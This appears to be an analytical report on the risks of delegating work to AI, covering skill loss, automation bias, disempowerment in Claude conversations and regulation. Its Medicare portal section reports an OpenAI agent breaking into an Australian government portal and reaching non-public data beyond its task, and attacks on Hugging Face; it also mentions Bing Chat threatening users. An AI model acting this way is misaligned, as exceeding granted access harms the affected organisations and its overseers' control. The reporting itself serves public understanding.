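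A session of about 15 minutes can't show that anyone has lost a skill for good. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test what people can do after AI has helped them, makes the same point about the short experiments. It also cites a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After they began using AI, their homework marks rose and their marks in closed-book exams fell. This result is more worrying than that of the fractions experiment because the study lasted longer and measured something schools care about. However, students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those who took it up may have differed in other ways.

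Work done with AI can also hide a lack of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The people who asked may have been weaker from the start. Whatever the cause, the study found that people's results with AI overestimated what they could do alone. A school or hospital that looks only at assisted work will not notice if people are losing the underlying skill.

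### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it led a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them, and later said the messages didn't sound like them.

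To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations. The models could usually judge only whether a conversation might disempower someone, because a transcript rarely shows what the person truly values or does next.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe type | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
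| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried a severe risk of false beliefs.

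These rates could be wrong in either direction. Some people who regretted following Claude's advice might never have come back to say so, in which case the true number harmed is higher. The ratings could also include false alarms. The models' ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose test on a scale with only four levels. Alarms about rare hazards are unreliable because even a few errors can make up most of the cases they flag. If the models wrongly gave one harmless conversation in 2,000 a severe rating, those mistakes alone would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent.

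Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment became more common, especially around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, different people were giving ratings, or users were confiding more. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which could be a problem if a company trains its chatbot to get good ratings. However, the researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

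Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic when they wrote the paper, so they had an interest in a reassuring result. The other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* and may have been inclined toward a worrying one. The four published their prompts, so other companies could repeat the study on their own chatbots.

### Losing a skill and losing control

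Sharma and colleagues don't treat every lost skill as disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want with GPS. Losing a skill matters more when people need it to understand their situation or to check the machine. For example, a doctor who can no longer find growths without AI also can't tell when the AI has missed one.

None of these studies measured whether people have less influence over the economy or the state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back, and it accepts that depending on AI does not necessarily lead to this. Even if the Polish result is right, the hospitals could presumably restore the lost skill by having doctors practise without AI.

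Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These would be much better evidence about their prediction than tests of individual skill. Sharma and colleagues suggest how effects on individuals might connect to that prediction. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and AI shapes the values in their joint work, then a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want. This too is an argument, and their data don't test it.

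### How much people delegate, and what they gain

More than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week by late 2025, according to figures that Sharma and colleagues cite. This shows how widely people use AI, but not how much work they delegate to it, because the count doesn't distinguish users who check every sentence from those who check nothing.

OpenAI's own figures show how hard checking has become. The company says it reviewed billions of test and training runs by its AI agents, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A person reading one record a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through 120,000, so a billion records would occupy more than 8,000 people for a year. OpenAI therefore uses AI models to help with the review, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*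 reports. Most of the checking is now itself delegated to AI, though people could still check a random sample.

The benefits of delegation can be substantial. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients, compared with 36.7 per cent without it. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports rates of 59.1 and 46.6 per cent in a Danish trial of 795 patients. The improvement was clear only among experts in Denmark and only among beginners in Norway, so it is hard to predict who will benefit. Zhou's hospital tried AI for three months, found no improvement, and stopped using it. There is still very little evidence on whether finding more adenomas this way prevents cancer deaths.

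If the average gain and the Polish loss are both real, doctors find adenomas in 8 more patients per 100 when they use AI and in 6 fewer when they don't. Because its doctors have become worse at working without AI, a hospital finds more adenomas overall only if it uses AI in more than about 43 per cent of its colonoscopies. This calculation may overstate the benefit of AI, because Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials might have compared AI with doctors whose unaided skills had already declined. It also leaves out what happens when the AI fails and the hospital has to do without it.

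### The Medicare portal, June to October 2026

Documents that the Australian government released in November 2026 give an almost day-by-day timeline of one response. An AI agent belonging to OpenAI, while researching medical spending, got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and gained access to non-public data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
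| 19 June | The agent gained access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident while reviewing past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that takes security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
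| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of it |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) and others date the breach to 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

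OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in the Australian government. Kwon said the company wanted to understand the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had seen it as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to contact. The information then took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office, a small example of institutional ignorance.

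OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the breach's impact "relatively minor". The way the breach was discovered is more worrying. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have known about it if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. OpenAI itself found the breach only during a review that followed its agents' attack on another company, Hugging Face, in July. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

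OpenAI says it now notifies those affected at once, even when its information is incomplete, and it told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia. The Australian government set up a taskforce and planned an AI safety law for 2027. It also began considering compulsory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

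### Pauses, promises and postponed rules

Also in 2026, AI developers paused some of their own work after safety incidents, and several large companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The European Union postponed its AI law's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The EU's rules would have been the strongest of these measures, because companies can end a pause or leave a voluntary accord whenever they choose.

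Most of these responses deal with sudden failures, which are easier to notice and regulate than a slow loss of skill or influence. Mandatory incident reporting would cover an agent that breaks into a government website, but not a doctor who gradually finds fewer growths. Even a legal duty of human oversight works only if the overseer can do the job well enough to spot the system's mistakes. The Polish hospitals could check this because their AI was switched off on some days. Other employers could check at little cost by regularly having staff complete a sample of the work without AI and comparing the results over time.

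## Which patterns carry over to AI delegation

The earlier hazards are a reason to test staff without AI only if AI delegation resembles them in some relevant way. Though AI has nothing physical in common with asbestos or infected beef, a pattern should still carry over if the condition that produced it is also present when people delegate work to AI. Benzene's effect on bone marrow has no bearing on chatbots, but an agency that must prove a risk nobody has measured will be slow to act whatever the risk is.

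By this test, most of the patterns carry over at least in part:

| Pattern in the earlier cases | Condition that produced it | Does the condition hold for AI delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence described conditions that no longer existed | Conditions changed faster than evidence arrived | Yes |
| Regulators relied on companies' data | Outsiders could not observe what was happening | Yes |
| Safeguards failed in everyday use | Safety depended on the habits of many people whom nobody checked | Yes |
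| Officials waited for strong proof | The people who gave the warning had to prove it | Yes |
| Healthy survivors hid the harm | Observers saw only the people still present | Partly |
| Harm outlasted the activity | Nobody could undo what had been done | Partly |
| The people who gained were not the people harmed | Companies took the profit while others took the risk | Partly |
| Harm stayed hidden for decades | The disease gave no early sign | No, at least for skills |

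### Results about systems that companies have already replaced

Governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Of those 77, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI.

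AI may have helped them despite this result. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.6. Models from mid-2025 probably gave beginners modest help, and a very large benefit is unlikely.

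It is harder to say what this implies about later models. The people using AI gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so the systems being tested changed twice before the trial ended on 22 August. The paper came out the following February. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst risk from the most advanced AI, because the tools are changing and people are getting better at using them.

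The latency lacuna, the gap that opens when conditions change faster than evidence arrives, also occurs in AI delegation, over months rather than decades. The asbestos manager could truthfully say that the air had become cleaner. AI models, however, have generally become more capable, so an old finding that they give little help to a would-be attacker becomes less reassuring each year. For ordinary delegation, it is less clear whether the risk is rising or falling, because a newer model may make fewer mistakes while its users check it less carefully.

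Researchers can rerun a set of written questions with each new model, but they can't easily repeat 39 laboratory sessions. It may be more useful to study things that change slowly, such as how much of a job people still do themselves.

### Data that only the developers have

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. The paper also quotes a legal guide warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help someone sue them. Unless a law requires companies to document dangers, their lawyers may advise them not to.

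Outsiders are better placed in one respect than they were with asbestos, because anybody can buy access to most AI models and test them, whereas inspecting the carding room required the factory's permission. Hong and colleagues tested models without any developer controlling the trial, although one of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up.

Outsiders can't see how millions of people use a model from day to day, for example how often they accept an answer without reading it. The developers hold those records, as Anthropic did for the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude. But information about declining skills would have to come from hospitals, schools and other employers. Most of them probably have no special reason to hide it, but they may never have collected it.

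### "A human checks it"

Officials allowed PCBs in transformers, assuming that owners would keep them sealed in. Many organisations similarly assume that a person will catch an AI's mistakes. Research on automation bias gives reason to doubt this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a widely cited 2010 review explained that people over-rely on machines because their attention is limited and they give less of it to a machine that is usually right.

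Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well doctors check an AI system that cites its sources. Each of 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer and its citations, judged whether the citations supported the answer, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The following table covers the decisions in which either the doctor or the AI, but not both, was right at first:

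| Who was right at first | Did any citation seem to support the AI? | Decisions | What the doctors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | 121 | 93 accepted the right answer (77%) |
| AI | No | 50 | 17 accepted it (34%) |
| Doctor | Yes | 23 | 8 kept their right answer (35%) |
| Doctor | No | 25 | 23 kept it (92%) |

The doctors usually noticed when the AI's sources didn't support its answer, but when a wrong answer looked well sourced, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the true rate at which doctors keep their correct answer in such cases could be anywhere from 17 to 53 per cent. The citations may also have looked convincing mainly on harder questions, where doctors had less reason to trust themselves. Even so, the errors they missed were the kind a busy reviewer would be least likely to question.

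The paper's counts also imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5 per cent of the decisions, more often than the doctors were with its help. The doctors accepted 17 of the AI's 48 wrong answers and rejected 61 of the 171 right answers that would have corrected them. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites randomised trials from 2025 and 2026 in which doctors working with AI did not reliably beat AI working alone, so an employer could reasonably question the purpose of having doctors check the AI.

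One answer is that the questions came from published tests, which the model may have seen in training. A version of the system built on the same family of models was right only 62 per cent of the time on open-ended questions about newer cases, though scores on the two formats are not directly comparable. It may also be worth having a person to catch the rare mistake that would kill someone, even if the average score falls slightly.

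Some safeguards against automation bias seem to help only a little. In one randomised study that *AI Consilium* describes, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not fix this. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely on AI less if they have to decide before seeing its answer. But Chanda and colleagues had doctors decide first, and most still abandoned a right answer when the wrong one seemed to have a good source.

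Conditions in a hospital are probably worse than in the experiment, where the researchers repeated the instructions above every item and nobody had patients waiting. Practice can vary widely even among trained staff who work with a known hazard. In 2001 the European Environment Agency reported that the radiation dose for the same X-ray examination could differ a hundredfold between hospitals.

Checking is even harder with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. If each of ten steps is 98 per cent reliable and errors are independent, about 18 per cent of jobs will contain a mistake, and a person who sees only the final result may have no way to find it.

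A transformer that kept in only two-thirds of its PCBs would not count as closed, and human checking of AI is roughly as incomplete. But unlike PCBs, wrong medical advice doesn't build up in the sea, and a second doctor may catch what the first one missed. An imperfect check can still be worth having, provided that nobody assumes it catches every error.

### People who learned the work before AI

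Of the 46 doctors in the dermatology study, only three were still in training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after training. The evidence on how well doctors check AI therefore comes mostly from people who learned medicine without it. Their competence shows little about doctors who train with AI, just as the health of the guests at the asbestos pensioners' party showed little about the workers who were missing.

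Beginners may be much worse than experts at checking AI advice. In the biology trial, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and laboratory supplies. The people using AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot bad advice because they already know the subject, while novices may not know what to ask next.

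If doctors who learn with AI are worse at catching its mistakes, an average for the whole staff could hide this for years. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors who learned without AI and catch 80 per cent of the AI's mistakes. Each year four of them retire, and their replacements, who learned with AI, catch only 40 per cent. The staff average would fall by only 1.6 percentage points a year.

| Years later | Doctors who learned with AI | Share of mistakes caught, all doctors |
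|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 20 | 72% |
| 10 | 40 | 64% |
| 25 | 100 | 40% |

The average falls by less than two points a year, which is easy to dismiss as chance. Comparing the four newest doctors with earlier recruits at the same stage would reveal the problem much sooner. Asking the newcomers how they feel would not reveal it, because people who get fluent help from AI tend to overestimate their understanding, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*.

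The condition holds, but the verdict is only "partly" because nobody knows whether newcomers are losing out. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while they had AI, so AI may teach some skills as well as replace others.

### Going back to the old way of working

Delegation is reversible in a way that PCB pollution is not. The hospital that tried AI for colonoscopies for three months stopped using it, and its doctors were still there and knew how to work without it. Stopping becomes harder once an organisation has cut its staff and stopped teaching the skill.

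In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, as electric power did. It took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station for electricity to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines and hire and train workers differently. But an owner who had rebuilt the whole factory could not return to the old system by switching off the power, so the changes that make a technology slow to adopt may also make it slow to abandon.

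The European Environment Agency similarly observed that once people commit to a technology, institutions and markets reinforce its position, even if the alternatives are much better. This makes it worth keeping some teaching posts and written procedures while doing so is still cheap. They would serve the same purpose as a record of where each PCB transformer was.

### Slow harm that tests can find early

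Mesothelioma took about 40 years to appear after exposure to asbestos, and a doctor could not have detected it a week after a worker inhaled the fibres. A skill can also decline slowly, but anyone can test it at any time. The Polish researchers looked for a loss of skill after three months, and the online experiments with fractions tested for one after 15 minutes. In this respect, AI delegation is more like benzene poisoning, which can appear within weeks, than mesothelioma.

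It may still be difficult to say which system caused a loss. If a doctor trains for five years and the hospital gets a new model every six months, the doctor will have trained with ten models. Each developer could truthfully say that its model no longer exists. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people who delegate a lot with people who delegate little, whatever models they use.

This conclusion applies only to skills. The larger warning is that people could lose influence over governments and economies. There is no agreed test for this, and nobody knows how long the harm would take to appear.

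### How much evidence to demand

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, saying that the approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence before regulating makes the evidence harder to get.

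They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on a certain use, from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue it is a reason to introduce reporting rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the largest models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and Britain one.

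This argument seems right about developers, and OSHA's experience with benzene supports it. But none of the 15 measures would require a hospital or school to find out what people can still do without AI. Reports on how people use a model after its release come closest, but a developer writing one would not normally know how well a user works without AI.

Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess which of three calls for more evidence came from the AI debate and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations sound alike, but people who are right to doubt a warning also ask for evidence, so the resemblance doesn't show that the AI warnings are sound. Casper and colleagues make a more substantial complaint, that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed industry ties.

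The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published an opposing argument in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). The paper argues that risk rules derived from the precautionary principle, such as the EU's AI Act, suited older systems trained for one purpose but do not suit chatbots, which people can use for almost anything. It recommends regulating particular applications case by case. This makes sense for a procedure like colonoscopy, where the skill and the harm are both specific, but a loss spread across many professions may be too small in each one for any regulator to act.

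### Where the analogy is weak

**AI delegation has no equivalent of a chemical dose.** In 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences published the "Red Book", which divided chemical risk assessment into four steps: identifying the hazard, relating the dose to the harm, measuring exposure, and combining these into an estimate of risk. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recommends this tradition as a model for AI, but acknowledges that AI models keep changing while the physics of radiation does not.

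Even exposure to AI is hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Neither figure measures how much judgement people had handed over. An agreed unit would not settle everything, as the benzene dispute showed, but without one people can't tell whether they disagree about the same thing.

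**The benefits reach users directly.** Asbestos companies profited while workers breathed the dust, but someone who uses a chatbot to draft a report both saves time and bears some of the risk. This is closer to Bradford Hill's example of cigarettes, where he wanted very strong evidence before the government interfered. The asbestos analogy still works when an employer chooses the system. A job applicant whom an automated ranking repeatedly places near the bottom gets none of the benefit and may never learn why.

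**Some producers issue the warnings themselves.** Monsanto predicted in private that PCB pollution would spread, whereas Anthropic's staff published their own study of how Claude might disempower people. A warning that goes against a company's interest usually deserves extra weight, but a developer who says AI will soon replace huge numbers of office workers is also advertising the product. Kapoor and Narayanan think predictions of this kind by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are unlikely to come true.

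**Governments have overreacted to technology before.** Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describe a 1995 US bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. They also describe the government's attempts to restrict encryption software, including a criminal investigation of one programmer. Courts and officials eventually lifted these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. These cases are a fair warning that overreaction can do harm, but like the EEA's cases they are hand-picked, so they can't show how often such fears are unfounded.

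Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the analogy for a more general reason. They expect AI to take decades to change the economy, as electricity did, which would leave time to notice problems and adapt. They say safety concerns and regulation slow adoption further in the riskiest fields. They also expect people to stay in control and spend more and more of their work supervising AI.

Their own example of a hospital tool suggests that these brakes don't always work. Epic's system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected a decision a doctor had already made. The problem came to light only after hospitals had started relying on the tool. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the whole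 prediction. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first giving it the right goals.

If AI turns most jobs into supervision, it matters a great deal whether people can supervise it. Slow adoption would help by giving employers time to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy. Casper and colleagues want something similar, though the two groups disagree about how worried to be.

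### Nanotechnology

People also raised the alarm early about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Around 2000, governments were investing heavily in it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew attention to the idea that self-copying "nanobots" might turn everything on Earth into "gray goo". Campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth disputed claims that the technology was safe.

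The United States responded by studying nanotechnology's risks while developing it. A federal programme brought together researchers, companies, teachers and campaigners, and a 2003 law confirmed the commitment to consult widely. An article in The Conversation credits this approach with helping nanotechnology to thrive. Andrew Maynard, who co-wrote it, helped lead the government's work on health and environmental effects, so he has some interest in that work's reputation. It's also impossible to tell whether the consultation prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent, and in 2013 the EEA still listed nanotechnology among its unresolved warnings.

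The gray goo never appeared, but this did not settle whether inhaling tiny particles was safe, because the two warnings needed different evidence. Similarly, evidence that AI will not take control of society would not show that doctors are keeping their skills, and a hospital that solves its skills problem has done little about the balance of power between people and AI.

The article criticizes American politicians for listening mainly to company executives and technical experts about AI. Murray's patient knew what had happened in the carding room long before any official did. When work is delegated to AI, trainees and the colleagues who work beside them may likewise be the most likely to notice a problem early.

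### A hospital's decision

Suppose a hospital's doctors use AI in every colonoscopy, and its managers are considering a rule that one in ten be done without it. The numbers here are invented. If the doctors would have kept their skills anyway, the rule causes a net loss of 1 unit, mostly because they miss some growths the AI would have caught. If they are losing their skills, the rule avoids a net loss of 20 units, because doctors who stay in practice can spot the AI's mistakes and keep working when it fails.

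The hospital should adopt the rule if the probability of skill loss is above 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5 per cent, by the same calculation as for a suspect pump. The Polish study found a loss and the Norwegian one did not. A careful reader might not think skill loss is likely, but would find it hard to justify a probability below 5 per cent, so the hospital should adopt the rule.

The figure of 20 is much more doubtful than the probability. Suppose it comes from a loss of 200 units if the doctors ever have to manage without reliable AI, multiplied by a 10 per cent chance that they will. Changing only that chance changes the answer a lot:

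| Chance that doctors will need the skill | Loss avoided | Adopt the rule if skill loss is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 5% |
| 5% | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 2 | 33% |
| 0.25% | 0.5 | 67% |

Someone who expects AI to be as dependable as the water supply can therefore accept that doctors are losing the skill and still reasonably reject the rule. The managers should spend at least as much time discussing how the AI might fail and what they would do that day as they spend arguing about the Polish study.

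The patients examined without AI also give up some protection for the sake of later patients. The hospital could reduce this loss by having a second doctor watch. For scans, which doctors can look at twice, it could ask them to record their own opinion before they see the AI's.

The rule also produces evidence, and the hospital can drop the rule if unaided results hold steady. But one hospital would need a long time to find out. If it does 1,000 colonoscopies a year, it will do 100 without AI, and chance alone could move a detection rate of 28 per cent by about 9 points either way, so the hospital could easily miss a fall as large as the Polish one. Twenty such hospitals would together do 2,000 without AI, and chance could then move the rate by only about 2 points, so somebody has to collect the figures from all of them.
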